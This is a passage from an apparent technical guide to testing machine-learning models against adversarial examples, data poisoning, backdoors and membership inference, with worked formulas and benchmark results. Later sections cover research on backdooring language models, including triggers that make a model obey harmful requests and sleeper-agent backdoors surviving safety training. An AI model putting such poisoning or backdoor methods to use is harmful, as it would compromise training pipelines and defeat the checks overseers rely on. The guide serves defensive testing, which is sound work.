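The leading network's clean accuracy is only about a point below the 94.78% of the undefended network on the list, but this gap understates the accuracy lost to hardening because the undefended network is far smaller. Bunzel compared hardened ImageNet models with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture and found that the hardened models were 8.5 points less accurate on average. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ the gap was 7.6 points, though he had to substitute a similar architecture for more than half of those models.

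A high score also applies only to the kind of change tested. Croce and colleagues tested an undefended network and three hardened ones on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The undefended network got 74.4% right and the hardened ones between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of damage, such as blur and noise.

### Where a fixed set of attacks fails

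RobustBench's admission rules exclude the defences that AutoAttack measures least accurately. A model must have gradients that are generally not zero, must give the same output for the same input, and must not run an optimisation loop on its input. These rules correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. Croce and colleagues also invite other researchers to submit adaptive attacks and want to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model, partly in case designers start tailoring defences to AutoAttack.

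Outside those rules, an AutoAttack score can mean very little. One popular defence adds noise to a picture, then uses an image generator to clean it before classification. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues (2025) found that earlier testers had made errors in computing gradients through the generator and had repeated their tests too few times to account for the randomness. When Kassis and colleagues corrected both problems, the defence failed, even when it took a majority vote over several cleaned copies.

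Models that follow the rules can also get scores that are too high. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) describes a test of SODEF, a defence that adds a block based on differential equations to a network. RayS, a black-box attack, was more effective against SODEF than AutoAttack, which suggests that the gradients were misleading. Giving AutoAttack twice as many steps and more restarts then lowered SODEF's accuracy by about nine points, but hardly changed the accuracy of most of the other defences. A larger network with the same defence ranks 17th on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list.

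Even adversarial training can mask gradients. Talluri reports that Li and colleagues (2025) found masking in TRADES, a widely used version of adversarial training, under some training settings. He also reports that another group's attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences, but he doesn't say by how much. Talluri's own tool screens for masking automatically, and he says it was right in 92% of the cases it flagged. That figure doesn't measure how many masked models the tool missed.

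For attacks that change only a few pixels, researchers use a separate suite, Sparse-AutoAttack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) presents a single attack that was significantly stronger than this suite in 8 of 13 comparisons and level with it in 4. Combining the two was stronger still. On an ordinary ImageNet network with 20 pixels changed, accuracy was 17.6% under the suite, 17.2% under the new attack, and 15.0% under both together.

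*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA, an attack derived from a different formulation of the problem, matched AutoAttack on RobustBench's top models. If those models' true robust accuracy were far below their scores, an independent attack would probably have revealed some of the gap. An AutoAttack score is therefore probably close to the true robust accuracy of a conventional, adversarially trained image network. For a new kind of defence, it is better to treat the score as a first screening and then run an adaptive attack.

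### When the attack code is at fault

The 102-attack comparison in the previous section comes from *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks rather than models. The researchers collected every version they could find of 20 attacks, from six libraries, including ART, Foolbox and CleverHans, and from the inventors' own code. They ran all 102 versions on five CIFAR-10 models and a selection on four ImageNet models. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per input, so that none could win just by running longer.

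To score an attack, they plot the model's robust accuracy against the budget and measure the area under the curve. A strong attack pulls the curve down quickly and leaves a small area. They compare it with the area for an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest change that any of the 102 found for each input:

optimality = (area if no attack worked − area for this attack) / (area if no attack worked − area for the best attack)

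If the three areas are 1.0, 0.55 and 0.4, the optimality is 0.45/0.6, or 75%. The published scores are averages over models.

Under the ℓ1 norm, ART's version of Auto-PGD scored 26%, against 90.9% for the inventors' code. Under ℓ∞, the scores were 77.5% and 97.5%. Both versions use the same mathematics, but ART by default starts the attack from five random points instead of one, which uses up the allowed passes before the search reaches the smaller budgets. A tester who uses ART with limited computing time should probably reduce the number of starting points.

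Another implementation of an attack can outperform the original. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original Auto-PGD code scored 39.1%, while AdvLib's version scored 97%. AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio loss by default, while the original used cross-entropy loss.

Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors. Foolbox's ℓ0 version of one attack and the Torchattacks library's version of DeepFool both crashed on certain batches of inputs. A less noticeable error affected another Foolbox attack, which succeeded on only about 40% of CIFAR-10 inputs even with no limit on how much it could change them. Any working attack should reach 100% under that condition.

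*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor and colleagues, 2021) describes a less obvious fault. Suppose PGD takes 40 steps, fools the model at step 22 and returns to a correctly classified point by step 40. The versions of PGD in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks all returned the last point, so the tester would count a failure even though the attack had succeeded at step 22. The paper proposes an automatic indicator that equals 1 whenever this happens, along with indicators for other faults. It divides those faults into ones caused by the model's loss, such as masking, and ones caused by the way the attack searches. Developers may have changed the libraries since 2021, but a tester can easily check by recording the model's prediction after every step.

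### Checks before believing a score

Some warning signs of a bad test follow from logic alone. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes most of those below. Checking for them takes little work compared with running an adaptive attack.

- **Accuracy should fall to nearly zero at a very large budget.** If every pixel can take any value, the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and no model can still answer "cat". A model that appears to survive this has defeated only the search. For payments, the tester should run this check with every field open to change. Once the bank's own records are frozen, the thief may really be unable to get some frauds through.
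- **A larger budget should never raise accuracy.** Every change that a small budget allows is also available under a larger one.
- **More iterations should not weaken an attack, and PGD should not lose to the one-step fast gradient sign method.** A longer search that keeps its best result can't do worse. If it does, the attack may be stuck, or the code may be returning the last point instead of the best one.
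- **A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one.** Someone who can see the parameters can do everything that someone without them can do, and more. When Square Attack finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradients are probably masked. The same goes for random guessing, with 100,000 or so random changes per input.
- **The attack must include any preprocessing.** If the bank cleans or rounds its inputs, a tester who attacks the bare model and then passes the results through the cleaning step will find that many of them stop working. The attack never had to survive the cleaning. A real attacker would design for it.

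A failed check means the score is too high by some unknown amount. Passing every check is weaker evidence that the score is accurate, because Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not cover every case of masking. A mediocre attack can also pass the checks if its results are consistent.

### Certified robustness

To certify robustness, the tester proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an input, rather than searching for one. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly with such a proof. It is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper limit. If a model has 54% accuracy under attack and 38% certified accuracy, its true robust accuracy is between 38% and 54%.

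One method, bound propagation, computes the range each number in the network can take when the input moves anywhere within the budget. With a budget of 0.08 per feature, the score of the original fraud detector, without the rounding, can fall by at most 0.08 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 1) = 0.56. The score stays above zero, so no change within that budget lets the payment through. At 0.1 the score could fall to −0.1, so the proof fails.

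For a linear model these bounds are exact. In a deep network they get looser with each layer, because simple versions of the method don't track how values inside the network depend on each other. Suppose two units always have the same value, anywhere from 0 to 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but simple bounds allow anything from −1 to 1. The method can therefore fail to certify a model that is robust. Tighter bounds take much more computing time, and exact answers for large networks are usually infeasible to compute. Engineers can train a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this generally reduces clean accuracy more than adversarial training does.

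Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size. It turns a model into a new one that adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with standard deviation σ. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p, which must be above one half, no change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The reason is that moving the input slightly only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. With σ at 0.25, a probability of 90% gives a radius of 0.32, and 99% gives 0.58.

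The tester has to estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level. A common choice is 100,000 noisy copies of each input and 99.9% confidence. Even if the model classifies all 100,000 the same way, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to classify. The proof covers only the smoothed model, so the bank would also have to run many noisy copies of every live input.

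Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who gave the method a firm theoretical basis in 2019, reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for changes up to an ℓ2 length of 0.5. Their clean accuracy was 67%, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of the same type. The usual ℓ2 limit for attacks on ImageNet is 3.0, six times as large. The guarantee is weaker still for changes to every pixel at once. A standard ImageNet input has about 150,000 numbers, so an ℓ2 length of 0.5 allows each to change by only about a third of 1/255 if all of them change equally, while RobustBench allows attackers 4/255.

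The proofs also depend on code. Talluri mentions a 2025-era benchmark, SoundnessBench, that exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

 

Gaussian noise makes little sense for payment fields such as the type of shop. ART's verification method for tree ensembles adds no noise, but its guarantee also covers only changes up to a fixed size, and a thief who can choose any amount and any hour can make larger ones.

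## How is a model tested against poisoning and backdoors?

An evasion test needs only a finished model. Poisoning happens earlier, and a team can test for it in two ways. In a pipeline test, the tester poisons a copy of the training data, retrains the model and measures the damage. This shows how much an attacker could achieve, but not whether one has already tried. The second test is to inspect the real dataset or the finished model for signs of tampering, usually without knowing what the trigger would look like or whether there is one.

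OWASP's AI Exchange similarly separates simulated attacks from performance validation, which tests the model on normal inputs to see whether poisoning has permanently altered it. Performance validation is the easiest check to run, but it is poor at detecting backdoors.

### How poisoning changes a model

Label flipping is the simplest method, because the attacker changes only the labels. Suppose 60 of 100 past payments at one type of shop were fraudulent, and a bribed investigator relabels 20 of those 60 as legitimate. The recorded fraud rate falls from 60% to 40%, so a model that flags payments with a fraud probability above 50% will stop flagging payments there.

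Feature collision is a form of targeted poisoning. Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to label a particular picture of a plane as a frog. They take a picture of a frog and alter it until the network's internal representation of it is close to that of the plane. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, write this as

minimise ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

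where f is the network's representation of a picture, t is the plane, b is the original frog, x is the altered frog, and β sets how closely x must resemble b. After training on several such frogs, the network treats that region of its representation as "frog", and the plane falls inside it. The attacker never has to touch the picture of the plane.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker usually adds a trigger to some training examples and gives those examples the label the attacker wants. Since the trigger always appears with that label, the model learns to associate the two while also learning its normal task. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* gives the example of a fraud detector that lets a transaction through because it is for one specific amount. Unlike feature collision, which works on a single picture, a backdoor works on any input the attacker can add the trigger to.

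In clean-label poisoning, the labels all look correct to a person checking them, so hiring several labellers, as OWASP recommends under ML02, doesn't help. Feature collision is meant to be clean-label, since the altered picture of a frog should still look like a frog. A clean-label backdoor is harder to plant because the attacker puts the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class, and the network can learn to recognise those from their ordinary features and ignore the trigger. The attacker therefore perturbs each picture first, as in an evasion attack, so that its ordinary features are misleading and the trigger is the easiest feature to learn.

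### Running a pipeline test

The tester first decides what access the attacker has. A thief who can only make payments controls many of the payment fields but not the labels. An investigator controls only the labels, and an intruder in the database may control both. Each kind of access calls for a different attack, and the results can differ greatly.

Next the tester chooses how many records to poison, ideally trying several amounts and reporting both the number of poisoned records and their share of the total. The test should use a copy of the data, in an environment that can't write to the live training table or to the location engineers deploy models from. Otherwise a test backdoor could end up in the payment system.

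Training starts from random parameters and shuffles the data, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. The tester therefore retrains with several random seeds for each amount of poison and trains the same number of models on unpoisoned data for comparison.

Finally, the tester measures clean accuracy on unaltered inputs and the attack success rate on inputs with the trigger. The success rate should exclude inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class, because the model would probably put them in that class without the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) also measures near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but different trigger on which the model behaves normally. A low figure means the backdoor is imprecise, so ordinary users may set it off by accident.

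### A backdoor that validation misses

Suppose a tester has 50,000 training images in ten classes of equal size. They take 500 images from the nine classes other than "bird", add a small yellow square to each and relabel them as birds. They then train one model on the altered dataset and another on the original.

On 10,000 unaltered test images, the clean model scores 94.0% and the poisoned one 93.8%, a difference of 20 images. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is

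√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.94 × 0.06/10,000) ≈ 0.0024

or 0.24 percentage points. The drop is smaller than that, so it could easily be due to chance. The tester then adds the yellow square to the 9,000 test images that don't show birds, and the poisoned model classifies 8,730 of them as birds. The attack success rate is 97%.

Anyone who relied on the held-out validation that OWASP recommends under ML02 would approve the poisoned model.

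If the engineers take their validation images from the poisoned dataset, about 1% of the images will have both the yellow square and the false label. The backdoored model gives nearly all of these the false label, which counts as correct, while the clean model is marked wrong for recognising most of them. The result is worse because the backdoored model would score about 93.8% and the clean model only about 93.1%, so a team choosing between the two would pick the backdoored one.

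Validation is more useful against poisoning that harms ordinary inputs. The OWASP AI Exchange calls this sabotage and considers it relatively easy to detect.

### Why published success rates vary

The 97% in this example is invented, and published success rates are a poor guide to how well an attack would work on a particular pipeline. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced four attacks on image classifiers in conditions close to those their inventors had used, and got success rates between 69% and 92%. They then tried more realistic conditions. With more standard training, which included random crops and flips of the images, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51%, and that of a related attack, convex polytope, fell from 88% to 19%. Mirroring the target picture cut feature collision's success rate to 7%. Some of the supposedly clean-label pictures were also visibly altered,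 including a cat that feature collision had made unrecognisable.

The researchers also built a benchmark with fixed rules. In one part, the attacker poisons 500 of 50,000 images, as in the example above, but can't relabel them or change any pixel by more than 8/255, except to add a small patch in the backdoor attacks. When the victim trained a network from scratch, five of the six attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the sixth, Witches' Brew, succeeded 26% of the time. The attacker in the example could relabel images, which makes a backdoor much easier to plant.

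Precise estimates take a lot of computation because each trial requires training another model. A success rate of 26% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points with 100 trials, but about 14 with ten, the number used for one of the original results.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the size of the dataset while keeping the poisoned share at 1%. The attacks' success rates changed, but with no consistent trend from one attack to another. A report that 1% of the data was poisoned is therefore incomplete without the dataset's size.

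These results are from 2020 and concern only image classifiers. They are a good reason to test one's own pipeline. They don't justify assuming that clean-label poisoning is harmless, because one attack succeeded 44% of the time on a larger image collection when the network was trained from scratch.

### Searching a dataset for poison

Activation clustering and spectral signatures are two ways to search a training set for poisoned examples. Both start with a network trained on the suspect data and examine its internal representations of the examples, one label at a time.

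Activation clustering splits the examples with a given label into two groups according to their representations in the network. The network should recognise real birds by their features and poisoned images by the yellow square, so their representations should differ. If one group is much smaller than the other or clearly separate from it, the tester inspects the images in that group. Here, the "bird" label covers 5,000 real birds and 500 poisoned images, so the smaller group should hold about 9% of the images.

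The method can remove clean data or fail to identify poisoned data. Some clean classes contain two natural groups, such as online fraud and fraud with a stolen card in a shop, and a careless tester might discard the smaller one. If the attacker relabels 5,000 images instead of 500, half of the "bird" images are poisoned, and the tester can no longer identify the poisoned group by its size.

Spectral signatures look for the direction in which the representations under one label vary most. Each example gets the score

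sᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

where rᵢ is its representation, r̄ is the average under that label and v is a vector of length 1 in the direction of greatest variation. The tester removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains.

This works only if the poison has a strong effect on the variation. If a share q of the examples is poisoned, and their average lies a distance D from that of the clean ones, the gap adds q(1 − q)D² to the variance in that direction. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, this is about 0.083D². With 25 among 5,025, it is about 0.005D², a seventeenth as much, and the ordinary differences between birds may well mask it. The tester also has to decide how many examples to remove without knowing how many are poisoned.

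The OWASP AI Exchange warns that attackers can also design poisoned examples to blend in with legitimate ones. A search that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

### Reconstructing a trigger

A team that has downloaded a model may not have its training data. Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, needs only the model and some clean inputs. Neural Cleanse, an early version for images, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any picture to a given class y:

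minimise over m and t the average of L(θ, (1 − m)·x + m·t, y) + λ · (sum of m)

Here m is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 that marks where the patch goes, t is the content of the patch, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. The tester repeats the search for every class. If nine classes need patches of around 150 pixels and "bird" needs only 12, the model probably has a backdoor that makes it predict "bird".

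This assumes that the trigger is small, looks the same every time and works on pictures of every class. A colour filter over the whole picture breaks the first assumption, and triggers designed to differ from one picture to the next break the second. Comparing classes doesn't work for the bank's fraud model, which has only two classes and so no group of normal ones to compare against.

A small patch may also work as a trigger even though nobody planted it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls such weaknesses "natural trojans". They arise when a model learns a bad shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. A natural trojan isn't evidence of an attack, but the bank may still want to fix it.

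People often can't recognise a reconstructed trigger. Reese and colleagues describe a method that came second in a 2024 competition and uses image generators to make reconstructed triggers clearer. When participants chose from eight options, 92% identified a clownfish trigger, but only 17% identified a strawberry and 5% an elephant-skin texture. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

### BackdoorBench

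Researchers often test a new defence against a few old attacks on a small dataset. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines 20 attacks and 32 defences in one code library and reports 11,492 results, each for one attack against one defence. The results cover four image datasets and four network designs, with 0.1% to 10% of the training data poisoned.

In the setting Wu and colleagues use for their overview, with one network design and 5% of the data poisoned, most defences greatly weakened the backdoors without much loss of accuracy on clean data. They worked well against BadNets, the basic attack with a visible patch, but Blended, an old attack that mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture, survived many of them. Most defences also did considerably worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three datasets with smaller pictures or fewer classes. Removing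 a BadNets backdoor from a CIFAR-10 model is therefore an easy test for a defence.

The effect of the share of poisoned examples depended on the defence. After activation clustering or spectral signatures, attacks usually succeeded more often as the share rose. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of poisoned examples that these defences miss. Against plain fine-tuning on clean data and Neural Cleanse, which also retrains the model to remove the trigger it finds, attack success first rose and then fell sharply as the share increased.

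The researchers examined this drop for fine-tuning and one clean-label attack. With 5% poison, the backdoored model got 99% of the clean fine-tuning data right, so fine-tuning had little reason to change it. With 10% poison, the model got only 92% right, and fine-tuning changed it enough to weaken the backdoor. A tester who tried only the largest amount of poison might conclude that fine-tuning is a reliable defense, even though an attacker who used less poison would do better against it.

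BackdoorBench also scores defences by their defence effectiveness rate. Ignoring cases where a defence makes things better or worse in an unexpected direction, this is

DER = (drop in attack success rate − drop in clean accuracy + 1)/2

If a defence cuts attack success from 97% to 7% and clean accuracy from 93.8% to 91.8%, its DER is (0.90 − 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.94. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5, so a DER of 0.6 is only a modest improvement over no defence.

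### TrojAI

In BackdoorBench, the researchers know which models have backdoors. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, tested detectors blind. It began in 2020, and its final report came out in January 2026. For each round, evaluators from NIST and other organisations trained a mix of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted programs to tell them apart. The rounds started with image classifiers and later covered text, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models.

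The teams settled on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running any inputs. It is fast, and works best on small models when the tester has similar models already known to be clean or backdoored. On large models, the signs of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion takes far more computing time, but Reese and colleagues called it "arguably the most successful" approach, particularly as models grew.

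Detectors often overfitted to the round they were built for. Many were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate or the length of training, and methods for images needed a lot of work before they could handle text. A high score in one round therefore didn't guarantee that a detector would work on a company's own model.

The April 2024 round on language models shows how much a detector's score can depend on the test models. The evaluators measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best detectors from four teams all scored a perfect 1.0, but every backdoor in that round had to work more than 95% of the time. When evaluators ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close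 to 0.5.

Twelve models is a small sample, and an earlier round on question answering gave a different result, with a median loss of under 0.05 from switching to less reliable backdoors. Still, an attacker who can try many times doesn't need a trigger that works 95% of the time, so a detector's test set should include weaker backdoors.

Reese and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activations of backdoored language models. The probes could usually detect when a backdoor was active, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.935 at the best layer. But they needed examples containing the trigger to train the probes, so the method is much more useful for studying a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

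The executive summary of the TrojAI report says that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". That seems too strong given the perfect scores in April 2024, although the models in that test had fixed phrases as triggers. The programme didn't cover agents or models with more than seven billion parameters, and newer attacks can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger.

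Removing a backdoor is also an unsolved problem, and Reese and colleagues warn that no current method guarantees complete removal. One of the more promising methods is selective amnesia. Engineers first retrain the model on clean data with random labels, so that it loses both its ability to do its task and the backdoor, and then train it on the task again. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, this can work with as little as 0.1% of the original training data.

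A bank usually has one model to check and no similar models to compare it with, so its task is harder than that of most TrojAI teams. The pipeline test can help because it produces several clean and several backdoored versions of the bank's own model. A tester can run a detector on these versions to see whether it works on that kind of model before trusting its result on the real one.

### Poisoning language models

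Large language models learn from text on the public web, where attackers can publish too. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training text.

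The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

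Models of every size trained with 250 poisoned documents learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100 documents. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably damaged text, and the models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended with a rise above 200.

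The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had 13 billion parameters. A tester who assumed the percentage had to stay the same would have expected the largest model to need more than 5,000 documents.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in two other experiments. In one, the researchers continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service gave a similar pattern.

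The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure it without further training, and it is not a general threshold for poisoning a language model. A backdoor that makes an agent take harmful actions only in certain situations may need more examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show whether the pattern continues in larger models.

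Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. But in an older study summarised by Reese and colleagues, poisoning 0.1% of the early training data had measurable effects after later training for three of four behaviours, and gibberish backdoors persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. In *Sleeper Agents*, another older study they summarise, backdoors survived standard safety training, and training against attacks sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger better. Those researchers didn't plant their backdoors during the first stage of training, so their result doesn't settle whether backdoors from poisoned web text would also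 survive.

These results mean that the bank shouldn't assume a growing table of payments will dilute an attack. It can check this in the pipeline test by keeping the number of poisoned rows fixed and adding clean ones. The results don't show that 250 payments would poison a fraud detector, which is a very different kind of model.

### Supplied models, feedback loops and altered parameters

The overlaps among OWASP's poisoning entries matter less once a team starts testing, because each entry suggests a different place to put the poison.

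For ML07, the transfer learning attack, the tester plants a known backdoor in a copy of the supplied model, fine-tunes it with the team's usual data and settings, and checks whether the trigger still works. An unaltered copy, fine-tuned and tested the same way, serves as a control. BadNets backdoors survived this kind of transfer in early research. Repeating the test with different numbers of layers frozen is useful because fine-tuning can't remove anything from a layer it doesn't change. The result shows how well fine-tuning would clean a backdoored model, but the tester still needs trigger reconstruction or another detector to learn whether the supplied model has a backdoor.

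Fine-tuning a public model has another drawback, even if the model is clean, because an attacker can download the same model and use it to design poisoned examples for the fine-tuning data. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, one attack that poisoned 25 of 2,500 fine-tuning images succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's base model and 8.5% of the time when the attacker had to use a different one. A team that fine-tunes a popular public model should therefore assume that attackers have it.

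To test for ML08, model skewing, the tester has to simulate the feedback loop over repeated rounds of retraining. Suppose the bank retrains every month. In each simulated month, the tester makes a limited number of fraudulent payments against the current model, as in Ventura's attack, lets the bank's normal rules label them, and retrains the model. The tester records how many frauds get through each month, then compares the results with a run of the same months without the attacker, because customers' habits change and the model would drift anyway.

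The timing of label corrections can decide whether the attack works. If customers report most frauds within three weeks, the bank may correct the labels before it retrains, and the attack may fail. A bank that retrains every night will train on the false labels before they are corrected. The simulation should therefore include realistic delays. It should also give the attacker only an outsider's access, such as a payment terminal or a feedback form, not write access to the table.

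To test for ML10, in which an attacker alters the model's parameters, the tester can edit a copy of the finished model and check which safeguards detect the change. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends recording a checksum, a short code computed from the file, when the team approves a model, and comparing it with the file's checksum before deployment. Changing even one parameter should make the comparison fail. The check should also cover the files that define the model's structure and prepare its inputs, since an attacker can put a backdoor in a network's design without changing its parameters. Malicious code in model files requires separate tests.

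A checksum can't reveal poisoning that occurred before the team approved the model. It also doesn't help if an intruder can replace both the model and the recorded checksum, so the test should include an attempt to replace both.

Ordinary validation would probably catch OWASP's scenario for ML10, in which a bank's cheque reader misreads a 5 as a 2. If all ten digits are equally common in the test set and the model misreads every 5, its accuracy falls by about ten percentage points. A careful intruder would make the model misread a 5 only next to a particular pen mark, and the bank would then have to look for that trigger.

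## Which of the other OWASP risks can be tested with tools?

Five entries on the OWASP ML list involve neither evasion nor poisoning. ART can test for three of them: model inversion (ML03), membership inference (ML04) and model theft through queries (ML05). For the other two, supply chain attacks (ML06) and output tampering (ML09), a bank needs ordinary security tools.

### Membership inference and the loss

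A membership inference test (ML04) measures how well an attacker could distinguish records that the model trained on (members) from similar records that it did not train on (non-members). The owner can easily check the guesses against the training table. The test does not change the training data, although OWASP's definition of ML04 wrongly implies that the attack does.

The simplest attack uses the model's loss on a record, which for a classifier is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If p is 0.98, the loss is 0.02, and if p is 0.80, it is 0.22. Training lowers the loss on members, so the attacker picks a threshold and calls every record with a loss below it a member.

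Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested this attack on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on 25,000 pictures, keeping another 25,000 as non-members. On an equal mix of the two, the attack was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But of the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, so the attack could reliably identify only pictures that were not in the training set.

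Average accuracy hides this difference, which matters a great deal to a bank. Suppose an attacker has records for a million people, 10,000 of whom are in the bank's training data. An attack that is right 60% of the time about both members and non-members would flag 6,000 customers and 396,000 strangers as members, which is close to useless. An attack with a true-positive rate (the share of members it identifies) of 2.2% and a false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly calls members) of 0.001% would flag 220 customers and about ten strangers. On an equal mix of members and non-members, this second attack would be right only 51% of the time.

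Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and plotting the full curve of the two rates on a logarithmic scale. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss attack identified no members.

Measuring such low rates requires many non-members. With 1,000, a false-positive rate of 0.1% is a single false alarm. Carlini and colleagues used 25,000 non-members and repeated the attack ten times, but a rate of 0.001% still comes to only two or three false alarms in total, so their results at that level are rougher than those at 0.1%. The non-members should also come from the same period as the members. If the bank compares last year's training payments with this month's new ones, the attack may only be detecting a change in customers' habits.

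### The likelihood-ratio attack

A single threshold works badly because records differ in difficulty. The model will probably score an ordinary supermarket payment correctly whether or not that payment was in its training data, but an unusual payment is more likely to get a confident, correct score if the model has memorised it.

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, judges each record against its own history. The tester trains many shadow models, which are imitations of the target, on random halves of the data, so that each record is in the training set of about half of them. For each record, the tester collects the shadow models' confidence in the correct label and rescales it:

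φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The rescaled values roughly follow a bell curve, so the tester fits one curve to the values from models that trained on the record and another to the values from models that did not. To get the attack score, the tester divides the height of the first curve at the target model's value of φ by the height of the second curve at the same point.

Suppose the target gives both the strange payment and the supermarket payment a confidence of 0.98, so φ is 3.89 for each and the loss attack would treat them identically. For the strange payment, the shadow models average 4.0 when they trained on it and 2.0 when they didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both cases. A φ of 3.89 is then about 16 times as likely if the payment was in the training data than if it wasn't. For the supermarket payment, the averages are 4.0 and 3.8, and the ratio is almost exactly 1.

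Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks, including one by Long and colleagues that makes confident guesses only about unusual records:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: accuracy on an equal mix | CIFAR-10: true positives at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-100: accuracy on an equal mix | CIFAR-100: true positives at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
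| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

Anyone who ranked the attacks by accuracy would have put Long and colleagues' last, although it exposes members that the loss attack can't.

LiRA is still the usual benchmark. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that it is widely regarded as the best black-box attack at extremely low false-positive rates. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) adds the condition that the attacker has enough shadow models. LiRA used 256 in the table above, which would take about 26 hours to train on one machine at six minutes each. That is practical for a bank testing a small fraud model, but perhaps not every month.

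Two methods take less computation than the full attack. In the offline version, the tester trains shadow models only without the record, then checks whether the target is unusually confident about the record compared with them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this identified at most 20% fewer members than the full attack with the same number of shadow models. A team can also track the ratio of the model's loss on test data to its loss on training data, which *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found to be strongly related to LiRA's success. Computing the ratio doesn't require an attack, so the bank could check it after every retraining and run LiRA when the ratio rises.

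The gap between training and test accuracy is an unreliable way to compare how easily different kinds of model can be attacked. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models had a much smaller gap than their ImageNet model, yet they were easier to attack at low false-positive rates.

### Privacy tools and language models

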